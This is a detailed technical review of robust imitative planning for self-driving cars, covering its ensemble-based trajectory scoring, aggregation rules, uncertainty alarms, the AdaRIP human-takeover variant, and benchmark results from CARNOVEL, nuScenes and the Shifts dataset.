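In most of the methods described so far, the planner forecasts what other road users will do and then estimates the risk of each candidate manoeuvre. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) present robust imitative planning (RIP) in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* RIP instead uses a deep ensemble to predict where an expert driver would take the ego vehicle, without forecasting where other road users will go. It looks for a trajectory that an expert would plausibly follow according to the ensemble's separately trained networks.

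RIP therefore doesn't compute a collision probability, and "risk" here means how implausible a trajectory is as expert driving. At the junction with the approaching car, RIP never estimates the chance that the car will turn off. It can learn to wait only because experts waited in similar scenes, which makes pulling out an unlikely trajectory. Engineers don't have to assign a numerical penalty to a crash, but the score also doesn't measure harm. Experts hardly ever drift onto an empty verge or drive into a cyclist, and recordings of good driving don't show that hitting the cyclist is far worse.

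*Shifts* (2021), which introduced a large driving dataset from Yandex, adapts RIP to forecast the motion of other vehicles. This is ordinary trajectory prediction, and a planner would still have to estimate risks from the forecasts.

### Deep imitative models

RIP's networks are deep imitative models, which Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine introduced in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018). Ordinary imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert, but makes it hard to direct the car to a new kind of goal. Planning with a reward function can pursue any goal, but engineers must write a reward that discourages every kind of bad driving. Rhinehart and colleagues train the network on recordings to learn what good driving looks like, and specify the goal only after training, when the car is driving.

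The model is a probability density q(y | x) over the ego vehicle's trajectory y in a scene x. In their version, x contains the car's last few positions, the state of the traffic light and a lidar scan, which the software condenses into a grid of 200 by 200 cells. The trajectory y consists of 40 positions over the next four seconds. For a goal G, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | G, x) = log q(y | x) + log p(G | y) − log p(G | x)

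The last term is the same for every trajectory, so the planner ignores it and maximises the sum of the other two. Rhinehart and colleagues call q the imitation prior and p(G | y) the goal likelihood. If experts turn left and right equally often at a T-junction, both turns have a high imitation prior, and the goal likelihood determines which one the planner chooses.

The goal can be a set of points, a region of road or a single point that the car may miss by some distance. In the CARLA driving simulator, Rhinehart and colleagues deliberately placed the goals on the wrong side of the road and loosened the goal term so that the imitation prior would outweigh it. The car completed all ten runs in the town where it had trained, spending about 0.3% of the time in the wrong lane. In another town, it completed seven of ten runs and spent about 3% of the time in the wrong lane.

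Engineers can also add penalties to the planning objective for hazards absent from the recordings. When the researchers gave the planner a map of simulated potholes, the car hit 10 of 230 in the training town, compared with 177 without the map. In the other town, the number fell from 82 of 154 to 35. But the car sometimes entered the opposite lane to avoid potholes, and successful runs fell from ten to nine in the training town and from ten to seven in the other. Engineers could add a term for predicted collisions in the same way, but Filos and colleagues use only the imitation prior and a goal.

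A single imitative model gives no reliable sign that a scene is unfamiliar. Its density over trajectories must integrate to 1 in every scene, so a model trained without roundabouts still assigns probability to trajectories through one, and may assign most of it to paths across the central island.

The input can also omit important information. In Tigas, Filos and colleagues' *Robust Imitative Planning*, an earlier workshop version of the method, the network receives the ego vehicle's recent positions and one current lidar scan. The scan shows where an approaching car is but not whether it is slowing down, which is what a driver waiting to pull out most needs to know. Every network in the ensemble lacks this information.

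### The density and its training

Filos and colleagues build the density of a whole trajectory from one Gaussian per time step:

q(y | x; θ) = N(s₁; μ₁, Σ₁) · N(s₂; μ₂, Σ₂) · … · N(s_T; μ_T, Σ_T)

Here s_t is the ego vehicle's position at step t, and θ is the network's weights. The network computes each centre μ_t and covariance Σ_t from the scene and all the earlier positions in the trajectory, which makes the model autoregressive. In Rhinehart and colleagues' version, each centre is the position the car would reach if it kept its velocity, plus a learned correction. If the last two positions were 9 and 10 metres along the lane, the next centre is at 11 metres plus the correction.

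Each Gaussian has a single peak, but the density of the whole trajectory can have several modes. Suppose experts pass a traffic island on either side. The first Gaussian covers slight drifts to the left and right. The network then centres the next Gaussian further in the direction the trajectory has drifted. After enough steps, nearly all the density lies on two separate paths.

The score of a trajectory is the logarithm of this density, not of a probability, and is a sum over the time steps. It depends on how narrow the network's predicted distributions are. A network whose standard deviations are twice as large in both directions gives its own best trajectory a score that is lower by log 4, or about 1.4, at each step, and by about 55 over 40 steps.

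Filos and colleagues train each network by maximum likelihood on its own bootstrap sample of the recordings, starting from random weights. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout in place of an ensemble. The example agent in OATomobile, their code library, has four networks. In their simulator experiments, the networks learned to imitate CARLA's autopilot, a program that drives by fixed rules, rather than a human expert.

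### Searching for a trajectory

The planner adds a goal term to the networks' scores. Filos and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian around a goal position g with a tolerance ε, so that, apart from a constant,

log p(G | y) = −‖s_T − g‖² / (2ε²)

With a tolerance of 2 metres, a trajectory that ends 4 metres from the goal loses 2 points. With 1 metre, it loses 8, so the planner may select a much more unusual trajectory to get closer. Filos and colleagues assume that a navigation system supplies the goal, that the car's exact position is available, and that a separate controller can carry out the plan.

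RIP plans by repeatedly adjusting a random trajectory, so it doesn't need a list of candidate manoeuvres. Every network scores the trajectory, and the planner combines the scores into one number. It then calculates how that number would change if each point moved slightly, and shifts all the points in the direction that raises it. Repeating this many times produces a trajectory that no small change would improve, though a very different one might be better.

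If a single network wrongly gives an odd trajectory a very high score, a planner that searches for high scores from that network alone is likely to favour that trajectory. When the planner cautiously combines scores from several networks, a trajectory usually needs a tolerable score from all of them, so an error in one does less damage.

A code sample in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, uses eight points and 20 gradient steps. With four networks, one plan takes 80 network evaluations, and the gradient steps must run in sequence.

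The sample code wouldn't work as printed. It negates the scores to turn them into losses, then takes the minimum for the worst-case option. This selects the network with the highest score instead of the lowest, so the worst-case and best-case options are swapped. The step size of 0.001 also lets each coordinate move only about 0.02 in 20 steps, so the plan barely changes. These faults are in a simplified example, and the code for the paper's experiments may not have them.

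Filos and colleagues also tried a faster search. They grouped the experts' trajectories by similarity and kept the centres of 64 groups as a library. The planner scores all 64 and takes the best, which was 20 times faster than gradient search and worked just as well in familiar scenes. But the library wasn't useful in the unfamiliar scenes that RIP is meant to handle, probably because trajectories from a town without roundabouts include few that fit a roundabout. Filos and colleagues therefore used gradient search for the driving tests. Tigas and colleagues had earlier reported a 400-fold speedup from a library of 128 trajectories and presented it as the way to plan in real time.

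OATML lists running several networks in real time as an open problem, and *Mimir* (2025), a paper on a later planning system, also criticizes ensembles for the computation they require.

### Combining the scores

Suppose three networks score four plans in an unfamiliar scene, and all the plans end equally close to the goal. The log-likelihoods in this table are invented.

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Average | Highest | Log of average density |
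|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −30 | −25 | −30 | −19 | −2 | −3.1 |
| B | −28 | −3 | −26 | −28 | −19 | −3 | −4.1 |
| C | −8 | −9 | −7 | −9 | −8 | −7 | −7.7 |
| D | −4 | −4 | −13 | −13 | −7 | −4 | −4.4 |

A planner with only network 1 picks plan A, although network 2 gives it a density more than a trillion times lower. Filos and colleagues call the rule for combining the scores an aggregation operator, and they compare three:

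RIP-WCM (worst-case model): maximise the lowest of log q₁(y | x), …, log q_K(y | x)

RIP-MA (model averaging): maximise (1/K)·Σ log q_k(y | x)

RIP-BCM (best-case model): maximise the highest of log q₁(y | x), …, log q_K(y | x)

RIP-WCM picks C, which has no score below −9. RIP-MA picks D, because the good scores from networks 1 and 2 outweigh the −13 from network 3. RIP-BCM, which Filos and colleagues include only as a baseline, picks A. The better choice between C and D depends on whether network 3 has detected a real problem with D or made a mistake.

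In an example from Filos and colleagues, three networks score three plans, two of which are catastrophic. The plans' lowest likelihoods are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so the worst-case rule picks the third plan, which is the safe one. Averaging either the likelihoods or their logarithms also picks the safe plan. The example therefore supports consulting several networks, but it gives no reason to prefer the minimum over either average.

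A weakness of using the minimum is that one badly trained network can cause a good plan to be rejected. Filos and colleagues justify it by writing that all models with a non-zero posterior probability "are likely", which is too strong, since a probability of one in a billion is also non-zero. In an exact Bayesian treatment, almost any setting of the weights could keep some tiny probability, and the minimum would then depend on absurd networks. In practice, the minimum covers only the networks that someone chose to train, and adding another can lower a plan's worst score but never raise it.

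Filos and colleagues acknowledge that a single pessimistic model can be a problem and suggest a softer alternative, CVaR taken over the networks instead of over outcomes. Averaging the worst two of three networks gives C and D the same score, −8.5, so this version falls exactly between RIP-WCM and RIP-MA in the example.

A less obvious weakness of RIP-WCM is that it takes the minimum of scores that may not share a scale. Suppose network 2 spreads its density more widely and gives every plan in the table 20 points less. It still ranks the plans in the same order, but its scores for C and D fall to −29 and −24. These are now the lowest scores for their plans, so RIP-WCM switches from C to D. RIP-MA is unaffected, because every plan's average falls by the same 6.7. Standard deviations only 28% wider at each of 40 steps would lower the score of a network's best trajectory by about 20.

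Pessimism about the networks also doesn't guarantee careful driving. In the left-turn example, the worst-case rule for costs made the car wait because waiting couldn't lead to a crash. Under RIP-WCM, the car stops only if every network gives stopping a reasonable score, which requires experts to have stopped in scenes that the networks treat as similar. If the recordings show cars driving steadily along an open road, stopping for a strange object may score worse than carrying on. RIP also always returns a plan, so the car follows the best trajectory even if it scores −60 under every network.

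### Whether RIP-MA is Bayesian

Filos and colleagues describe RIP-MA as the Bayesian answer to uncertainty about the model, and say that it uses the "predictive posterior". The standard Bayesian average is different. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey of ways to combine densities, describes Bayesian model averaging as a weighted average of the densities themselves, with the models' posterior probabilities as weights. For K equally probable networks, a plan's score would be

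log[(1/K)·Σ q_k(y | x)]

RIP-MA averages the logarithms of the densities, which gives the logarithm of their geometric mean. Filos and colleagues label it "Geometric Mean" in their table of operators. The survey calls this kind of combination log-linear pooling.

In the table, the order of these operations changes which plan is chosen. A scores best, at −3.1, when the densities are averaged. Two of the networks give A almost no density, but that only divides network 1's density by three, which lowers the score by log 3, or 1.1 points. In a geometric mean, one tiny density makes the whole product small. The Bayesian mixture therefore behaves much like the best-case rule here, and Tigas and colleagues listed the logarithm of the summed densities as a "Soft Optimistic" baseline.

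Choosing A is consistent with the probabilities. If each network is equally likely to be right, an expert's trajectory is more likely to fall within a few centimetres of A than of any other plan in the table. But there is also a two-in-three chance that an expert would almost never choose A. The density measures how likely a close match is, while a planner mainly needs to avoid a disastrous mismatch. The usual Bayesian remedy keeps the mixture as the forecast and chooses the plan with the lowest expected loss, as in the left turn with three forecasts. RIP can't do this because it has no model of how bad different mistakes would be.

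RIP-MA can still be called Bayesian in another sense. In Bayesian decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. If the utility of a plan under a network is its log-likelihood, the expected utility is exactly the RIP-MA score. Filos and colleagues suggest this interpretation, and Tigas and colleagues labelled the rule "Bayes' Optimal". The reasoning is valid, but the result depends on the choice of utility. If the utility were the density instead of its logarithm, A would have the highest expected utility. The case for the logarithm is practical, since it heavily penalises a plan if even one network gives it a density near zero.

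When the networks differ only slightly, RIP-MA is approximately the Bayesian mixture with a penalty for disagreement:

average of the logs ≈ log of the average density − u/2

where u is the variance of the networks' scores. For plan C the two averages differ by 0.31, and half the variance is 0.33. The approximation fails when the networks differ widely, as they do for A, but the average of the logs is never higher than the logarithm of the average. RIP-MA is therefore more cautious than ordinary Bayesian averaging and usually less cautious than RIP-WCM.

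Every network in Filos and colleagues' ensemble has the same weight, so RIP-MA doesn't give more influence to the more probable models, although they write that it does. They also call its choice "the Pareto efficient solution", which means that no alternative does better under one network without doing worse under another. That is true of D, but also of A, B and C, so it doesn't help to choose among the four.

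### Disagreement as a warning

RIP also uses the ensemble to detect unfamiliar scenes. For a trajectory y, Filos and colleagues measure the disagreement as

u(y) = Var[log q_k(y | x)]

where the variance is across the networks. In the table it is 149 for A, 129 for B, 0.7 for C and 18 for D. A high value is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar scene.

The size of u depends heavily on how confident the networks are. Suppose a plan passes through network 1's most likely position at some step, while network 2's most likely position is half a metre to the side. If both networks have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, network 2's score is lower by 12.5. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, it is lower by only 0.5. The half-metre difference therefore contributes 39 to the variance in the first case and 0.06 in the second. This may be reasonable, since two confident forecasts that differ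 by five standard deviations can't both be right, but it means that a given value of u doesn't correspond to a fixed distance on the road.

The measure also misses trajectories to which all the networks assign similarly low likelihoods. If each network gives a plan a score of −40, the variance is zero. A second alarm based on the average score might catch this case, though a likelihood can also be low just because a network's predictions are spread widely.

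Another difficulty is that the software checks u only for the plan it has chosen. In the scene shown in the table, RIP-WCM chooses C, for which the disagreement is 0.7, while RIP-MA chooses D, for which it is 18. The minimum favours plans that no network scores very low, and the networks often give these plans similar scores. A planner that is good at finding such plans will therefore raise fewer alarms, even when the networks disagree sharply about all the others. This is acceptable if C is safe, but if the networks agree about C only by coincidence, the check will miss the evidence that the scene is strange.

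### Asking a human: AdaRIP

Choosing a cautious plan isn't always enough in an unfamiliar scene, and Filos and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive version, AdaRIP. It works as follows at each step:

1. The planner finds the best trajectory with RIP and calculates its disagreement u.
2. If u is at or below a threshold τ, the car follows the trajectory.
3. If u is above τ, the software asks an expert what to do, and the car follows the expert's trajectory instead.
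4. The software stores the scene and the expert's trajectory, and updates the networks on the stored examples.

With a threshold of 10, the planner in the table would request help if it used RIP-MA and drive on if it used RIP-WCM. Filos and colleagues use validation data to set the threshold so that the alarm misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous scenes. The alarm may miss a different share in kinds of scenes that the validation data don't contain.

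False alarms limit how low the threshold can go. A car that plans twice a second and wrongly asks for help with one plan in a thousand would raise a false alarm about every eight minutes on average. People are likely to start ignoring requests that are wrong this often.

AdaRIP is one of several methods in which an expert supplies corrections as the learner drives. An earlier one, DAgger, records what the expert would do in the situations the learner gets into. AdaRIP adds the use of epistemic uncertainty to determine when to request a correction. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to a car that learns from rewards. Its ensemble is a set of output layers on one shared network, which takes less computation than training separate networks but makes shared errors more likely. Each output layer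 predicts the distribution of future reward, and one version of the method measures how much the CVaR values of these distributions differ. This ties requests for help to bad outcomes more directly than RIP's likelihoods do.

### Whether a human can take over in time

Filos and colleagues write that AdaRIP can adapt "without compromising safety". This depends on the expert responding in time, because a real car keeps moving while a person decides. In their experiments, the expert was again the simulator's autopilot, which responds immediately, and a simulator can pause for a response anyway.

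To test the alarm, Filos and colleagues record the uncertainty four seconds before a crash, a window based on studies of drivers' reaction times. At 50 km/h a car covers 56 metres in four seconds, and an attentive driver can usually brake within that time. But one of the studies they cite measured the braking of unalerted drivers who were already driving. Someone who has been reading a message must first look up, understand the scene and take hold of the wheel. AdaRIP also needs the driver to do more than brake, since the driver has to provide a good trajectory through a scene where the software is uncertain. If the object causing the uncertainty appears only two seconds ahead, the driver gets at most two seconds' warning.

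A robotaxi may have no driver. *Shifts* suggests that a car with high uncertainty could take extra care or ask a remote operator for help. The operator has to understand the scene through cameras and a data link, so asking for help works best once the car has stopped somewhere safe. Filos and colleagues also mention switching to a safe default policy, which needs no human. But they don't specify one, and stopping is a poor default halfway across a junction. AdaRIP looks most practical for slow or static problems, such as an unusual road layout that the software detects well in advance.

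AdaRIP also trains on the driver's reaction. A driver who gets a sudden alarm may swerve or brake much harder than necessary, and AdaRIP would store this as expert driving. A company could have engineers review the recordings before using them, but the car would no longer learn from them immediately.

Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. AdaRIP updates the networks only on the stored examples, so a car that has just learned a roundabout might handle ordinary junctions less well. Mixing in the original recordings would reduce the forgetting but make each update slower. They also acknowledge that AdaRIP uses data inefficiently, a serious drawback when every example requires a person to intervene. They leave both problems to future work, which could substitute any method that can update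 the networks from a few examples.

The updates can also make u a less reliable warning. All the networks learn from the same new examples, so their scores in similar scenes should move closer together and u should fall, as Filos and colleagues intend. But the networks may all learn the same wrong behavior from one driver's correction, and u would then be too low to trigger a request for help the next time.

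## What tests of robust imitative planning found

Filos and colleagues tested RIP in 2020 on recorded traffic and in a driving simulator, and it did better than a single imitative model in both. Later tests, mostly by other researchers, have been less favourable.

### Recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore

The recorded traffic came from nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in the two cities. In this open-loop test, the researchers measured each planned trajectory's average distance from the recorded one. The dataset includes no goals, so RIP searched for the trajectory that its networks scored as most expert-like, starting from 50 random trajectories.

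Over 2,073 scenes in Boston, the single model had an average error of 3.64 metres. An ensemble reduced this to 3.53 metres when the planner judged each trajectory by its highest score from any network (RIP-BCM), 3.39 with the average score (RIP-MA) and 3.29 with the lowest (RIP-WCM). Part of this gain may come from having several networks, whatever the rule for combining their scores. RIP-BCM isn't cautious at all, yet it achieved about a third of the total reduction. RIP-MA achieved about 70%, so the worst-case rule reduced the error by only another 0.1 metres.

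Filos and colleagues write that RIP consistently outperformed the best existing methods, but their figures, if taken at face value, contradict this on one measure. When each method gets five attempts and only the closest counts, a rival called CoverNet has an error of 2.41 metres, while RIP-WCM has 2.66 in Singapore. The CoverNet figure probably describes the whole dataset rather than Singapore alone, because the scores for CoverNet and two other rivals were taken from earlier papers, and each rival has identical scores for Boston and Singapore.

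A bigger limitation is that the researchers couldn't choose which scenes went into the training and test sets, so they couldn't guarantee a distribution shift between them. The results show that RIP was more accurate on new scenes, but not that it copes better with unfamiliar kinds of scene. Manas and colleagues later used the same dataset for such a test, training in one city and testing in the other.

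### Unfamiliar roads in a simulator

To create a definite shift from the training conditions, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator. All the methods learned from recordings of CARLA's autopilot in one town, which has no hills or roundabouts. The methods then drove 27 routes: seven with turns that aren't right angles, four with hills, five with roundabouts and eleven in heavy traffic. Each route had ten trials with random starting conditions. A trial succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

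| Method | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitative model | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| RIP-BCM (highest score) | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| RIP-MA (average score) | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| RIP-WCM (lowest score) | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |
| Rival with privileged information | 3% | 5% | 0% | 65% |

Both cautious versions beat the single model on every kind of route. RIP-BCM, which has the same ensemble but no caution, did slightly better than the single model on two kinds and worse on the other two. This is the best evidence that the way of combining the scores matters, not just the number of networks. The results don't show whether the minimum or the average is the better choice, since each did better than the other on two kinds of route. On roundabouts, even the better of the two cautious versions failed in more than half of the trials.

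Filos and colleagues call their published margins of error standard errors, but the numbers fit the standard deviation across the ten repetitions. RIP-MA's result on hills, for example, is 97.5%, plus or minus 7.9. That is 39 successes in 40 trials, so nine repetitions of the four routes were perfect and one had a single failure. Nine scores of 100 and one of 75 have a standard deviation of 7.9, while the standard error of their mean is only 2.5. Taken as standard errors, the published margins look too wide to support firm conclusions. On abnormal turns, they are 11 percentage points for the single model and 14 for RIP-WCM. If the other margins shrink by the same factor as the one for hills, most of RIP's leads over the single model are too large to be chance variation between repetitions.

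But ten trials on one roundabout provide little evidence about performance on another. In a typical repetition, the single model completed one of the five roundabout routes and RIP completed two. RIP also led by about one route on the hills and the abnormal turns. A different choice of roads could easily have made these leads larger or smaller.

RIP-MA also committed more infractions than the single model on abnormal turns, 7.9 per kilometre against 5.6, although it failed in fewer trials. RIP-WCM had the lowest rate, at 4.9. The column heading multiplies these rates by 0.001, but that is probably a mistake, because it would leave less than one infraction in all 70 trials. Multiplying the rates by the average distances gives about 56 infractions in RIP-MA's 11 failed trials and about 42 in the single model's 18. RIP-MA seems to have failed less often but with more infractions per failure,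 though the rates vary so much between repetitions that this could be chance.

LbC-GT matched RIP in busy traffic. LbC-GT reads the exact state of the road and the other vehicles from the simulator, which no real car can do. Matching it is a respectable result for RIP, which works from lidar. LbC-GT failed almost every trial on the unfamiliar road shapes, so knowing its surroundings exactly did not protect it from that kind of shift. But the two methods may not have faced equivalent trials. In busy traffic, LbC-GT drove an average of 400 metres and RIP about 170, which is odd if they followed the same routes with the same success.

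### Driving tests by other researchers

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues tested RIP in more ordinary conditions, using the same code library. Each method attempted 100 journeys among other cars in the town where it had trained and 100 in a second town. A journey failed if the car hit another car or barely moved for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

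| Method | Training town: stalls | Training town: collisions | Second town: stalls | Second town: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitative model | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| Single model's path at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| Causal imitative model | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |

RIP failed more often than the single model in both towns, 77% against 65% in the first and 83% against 74% in the second. It also failed more often than a crude baseline that followed the single model's path at a constant speed. With 100 journeys per town, neither gap between RIP and the single model is large enough to show that RIP is worse, but there is no sign here that the ensemble helps.

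More than half of RIP's failures were stalls. The standard explanation is that a stationary car in the recordings usually stays still for the next moment, so a network can learn to wait because the car is stationary rather than because a light is red or another car is in the way. Every network in an ensemble can learn the same error from the same recordings. Combining their scores cautiously doesn't correct it, and may make it worse if all the networks rate staying put as normal.

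Samsami and colleagues' own method, the causal imitative model, takes the path from a single imitative model and sets the speed separately, using two learned variables that mainly describe the car in front. Its task is easier because the simulator gives it the outlines of all the other vehicles. Still, its large lead suggests that RIP's main weakness in ordinary traffic was how it controlled speed around other cars, and that adding more networks of the same kind would not improve this.

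These failure rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Filos and colleagues note that single imitative models had completed almost 100% of an earlier CARLA benchmark in the same second town, where Samsami and colleagues found 26%.

In *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022) also tested a method called DGP on CARNOVEL. DGP uses one network, rather than an ensemble, to predict several possible goals for the ego vehicle a short distance ahead. A controller with a model of the car's steering and acceleration then works out how to reach each goal. DGP succeeded in 83% of trials on abnormal turns, 76% in busy traffic, 100% on hills and 80% on roundabouts. It beat RIP-WCM in every scenario type except abnormal turns.

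The roundabout result, nearly twice RIP's, is probably due largely to DGP's inputs. DGP receives waypoints along the route, fits a smooth curve through them and predicts its goals relative to that curve. If the waypoints lead round the island, the network doesn't need to have learned what a roundabout is. In busy traffic, DGP committed more infractions than RIP-WCM, 5.5 per kilometre against 3.2. Francis and colleagues copied RIP's scores from the 2020 paper, although they warn that results from different versions of CARLA aren't comparable, so the comparison is too loose to rank the two methods. It still suggests that giving a planner the shape of the road can help more on an unfamiliar layout than measuring the planner's uncertainty.

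### Warnings before a crash

A planner that fails on most roundabouts could still be useful if it warned of its failures. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 CARNOVEL scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They measured RIP's uncertainty as the variance of its networks' scores for the chosen plan, and the single model's as the plan's negative log-likelihood, which is high when the plan looks unlike expert driving. They chart the results and conclude that RIP's variance was a useful detector but the single model's likelihood was not.

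The paper reports neither the share of crashes that the variance would have caught nor the rate of false alarms. Both matter, because an alarm that sounds in every scene catches every crash. Fifty crashes would also give only a rough estimate of the share caught. If the alarm caught 40 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The test also changes both the number of networks and the quantity measured. Including the ensemble's average likelihood would have shown whether disagreement among the networks, in particular, predicts crashes.

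The benchmark also has a "recovery score", the success rate in unfamiliar scenes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail. RIP scored higher than those methods, but the definition almost guarantees this because it excludes every scene in which they succeed.

The researchers then tested AdaRIP, the version that requests help, on the tasks where RIP had done worst. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations from the autopilot, which is encouraging, though almost any learner should improve at a roundabout after watching an expert drive it. To show that uncertainty is a good basis for deciding when to ask for help, the researchers would have had to compare AdaRIP with a version that requests the same number of demonstrations at random. They also chose the level of disagreement at which AdaRIP requests help by using the crash test, which took place on the same unfamiliar tasks.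 A company entering a new city would not have such crash data.

### Real scenes from new cities

*Shifts*, a 2021 paper co-written by two of RIP's inventors, tested RIP's uncertainty estimates on real traffic. Its dataset contains 600,000 ten-second scenes that Yandex's self-driving cars recorded in six places. The networks trained on about 388,000 scenes from Moscow in dry weather. The final test combined another 27,000 dry scenes from Moscow with 10,000 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, some of which had rain, sleet or snow. For each scene, the ensemble received an overhead map of the road and traffic at a single moment, predicted where other vehicles would go in the next five seconds, and gave each forecast an uncertainty score.

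The researchers used a statistic called ROC-AUC to measure how well this score separated unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. If the software raises an alarm whenever the score is above a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of unfamiliar scenes caught against the share of familiar scenes that set off the alarm, for every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random scores give 50%. If three familiar scenes score 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar scene scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the ROC-AUC is 83%.

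RIP's uncertainty scores barely distinguished Moscow from the new cities, with results between 49% and 53%. This held for both types of network tested, the deep imitative model and a simpler behavioural cloning network, and ensembles of five did no better than single networks. Yet the new cities were harder: for five behavioural cloning networks, the average displacement error, weighted by the confidence in each forecast, was 1.03 metres in Moscow and 1.30 metres in the new cities.

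*Shifts* suggests that aleatoric uncertainty may be the cause. If ambiguous scenes, such as cars approaching junctions, are common everywhere, their high uncertainty scores hide any increase due to an unfamiliar city.

The design of the test supports this explanation. Its score was the average log-likelihood of the best trajectories with the sign reversed, rather than the variance that Filos and colleagues had proposed. This score rises whenever forecasts are spread out, whatever the cause. In a weather-forecasting task in the same paper, measures of disagreement within an ensemble reached a ROC-AUC of 78% to 84%, while measures of total uncertainty reached about 66%. Disagreement might therefore have done better on traffic as well. However, a variant of the driving score that also penalised disagreement stayed close to 50%, which is some evidence against this. The weather task was probably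 also easier, because the shift was from warm and mild climates to snowy and polar ones.

Two features of the dataset also made the cities hard to tell apart. Yandex deliberately included more scenes in which its own prediction system had made mistakes, so the Moscow scenes were probably more difficult than ordinary Moscow traffic. The networks' overhead map had only one pixel per square metre and showed snow only through its effect on how people drove.

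### A new city is not the same as danger

A ROC-AUC near 50% would be a serious failure for a detector of new cities, but a planner doesn't need such a detector because the car's position already shows which city it is in. Most scenes in Ann Arbor are probably no more dangerous than scenes in Moscow. A perfect detector would still flag a car driving straight along an empty street in Ann Arbor, and it would not flag a tow truck passing with a pickup at an odd angle in Moscow. *Shifts* similarly argues that a model can be accurate in some unfamiliar scenes and inaccurate in some familiar ones, so its uncertainty should follow its likely error.

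The paper therefore includes a second test, which sorts the forecasts from most to least uncertain, replaces them with the correct answers in that order, and tracks how much error remains. The area under the resulting error curve is small if the most uncertain forecasts are also the worst. For behavioural cloning, the area was 10.6 with five networks and 12.9 with one. Replacing the forecasts in random order would give about 33, half the average error. The uncertainty score was therefore quite good at finding bad forecasts, and using five networks improved it. With deep imitative models, the type that RIP uses for planning, the score also beat random order, but five networks (15.2) did slightly worse than one (14.3).

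So although the scores couldn't identify a new city, they were useful for deciding which forecasts to distrust. That is closer to what a planner needs, but the size of a forecast error doesn't show whether it endangers the ego vehicle.

Others soon improved on these baselines. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes an approach that came second in a competition on the dataset and significantly improved on the benchmark. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) adds a term to the training loss of both types of network so that their uncertainty follows their error more closely.

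### Newer detectors and the limits of disagreement

The best recent result on the original task of separating the cities comes from a method without an ensemble. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) trains a small additional network to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half. The second half has already been observed, so the software can calculate the loss immediately. The score is the size of the loss's gradient, which measures how sharply the loss would change if the values entering the last layer changed slightly. This score reached a ROC-AUC of 71% on the Shifts data, compared with 57% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison and 51% to 53% for the RIP baselines. Using the loss itself as the score gave only 51%.

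The score was less dependable on a second dataset, from which the researchers had removed left turns, right turns or fast driving before training. Unfamiliar trajectories often scored lower than familiar ones. An engineer can't use the score to set an alarm without knowing in advance whether unfamiliar driving will raise or lower it. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training had not worked properly after they removed so much data.

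They also tried to detect danger directly. In a simple traffic simulator, they compared 1,000 safe runs with 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the score one second before impact. The ROC-AUC was about 96% at junctions and roundabouts. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that second and needs about 12 to stop under hard braking, so the warning is only just early enough for a stationary obstacle and too late for a human who has to take over. None of the rival methods in this test measured disagreement between networks, so the test doesn't show whether measuring disagreement would have worked as well.

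Haklidir (2026) tested ensemble disagreement in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, using a simulated motorway where other vehicles randomly disappear from the ego vehicle's view. The ego vehicle learns by trial and error, guided by a teacher that can see every vehicle. Five small networks predict what the ego vehicle will observe next, and the more their predictions differ, the more closely the ego vehicle follows the teacher. When half of the vehicles were hidden at any moment, the guidance fell to its minimum within about the first 3,000 of 50,000 training steps.

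Disagreement among the networks did not reveal hidden vehicles because the software recorded each one as a row of zeros, both in the networks' input and in the observation they had to predict. The networks soon agreed about the zeros. A version that gradually reduced the guidance on a fixed schedule earned an average reward of 116.5, compared with 89.2 for the version that used disagreement. Haklidir proposes training the networks to predict the full traffic scene, including the hidden vehicles, but has not tested this.

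The experiment had only three runs per method and used disagreement to control training, not to choose manoeuvres. But the problem doesn't depend on those details. RIP's networks all receive the same lidar scan, so if a van hides a cyclist, they can all give driving past the van an equally high score.

### What has replaced these baselines

Recent planners mostly estimate uncertainty from one model instead of comparing several. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) draws many candidate trajectories from a single diffusion planner, and a simple rule based on their uncertainty raised the planner's driving score in CARLA by 1.7%. *DriveMind* (2026) keeps several weighted interpretations of the scene, updates the weights as the car drives, and measures uncertainty by how evenly the weights are spread. Both methods avoid training several networks,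 but neither uncertainty measure shows whether the model is right.

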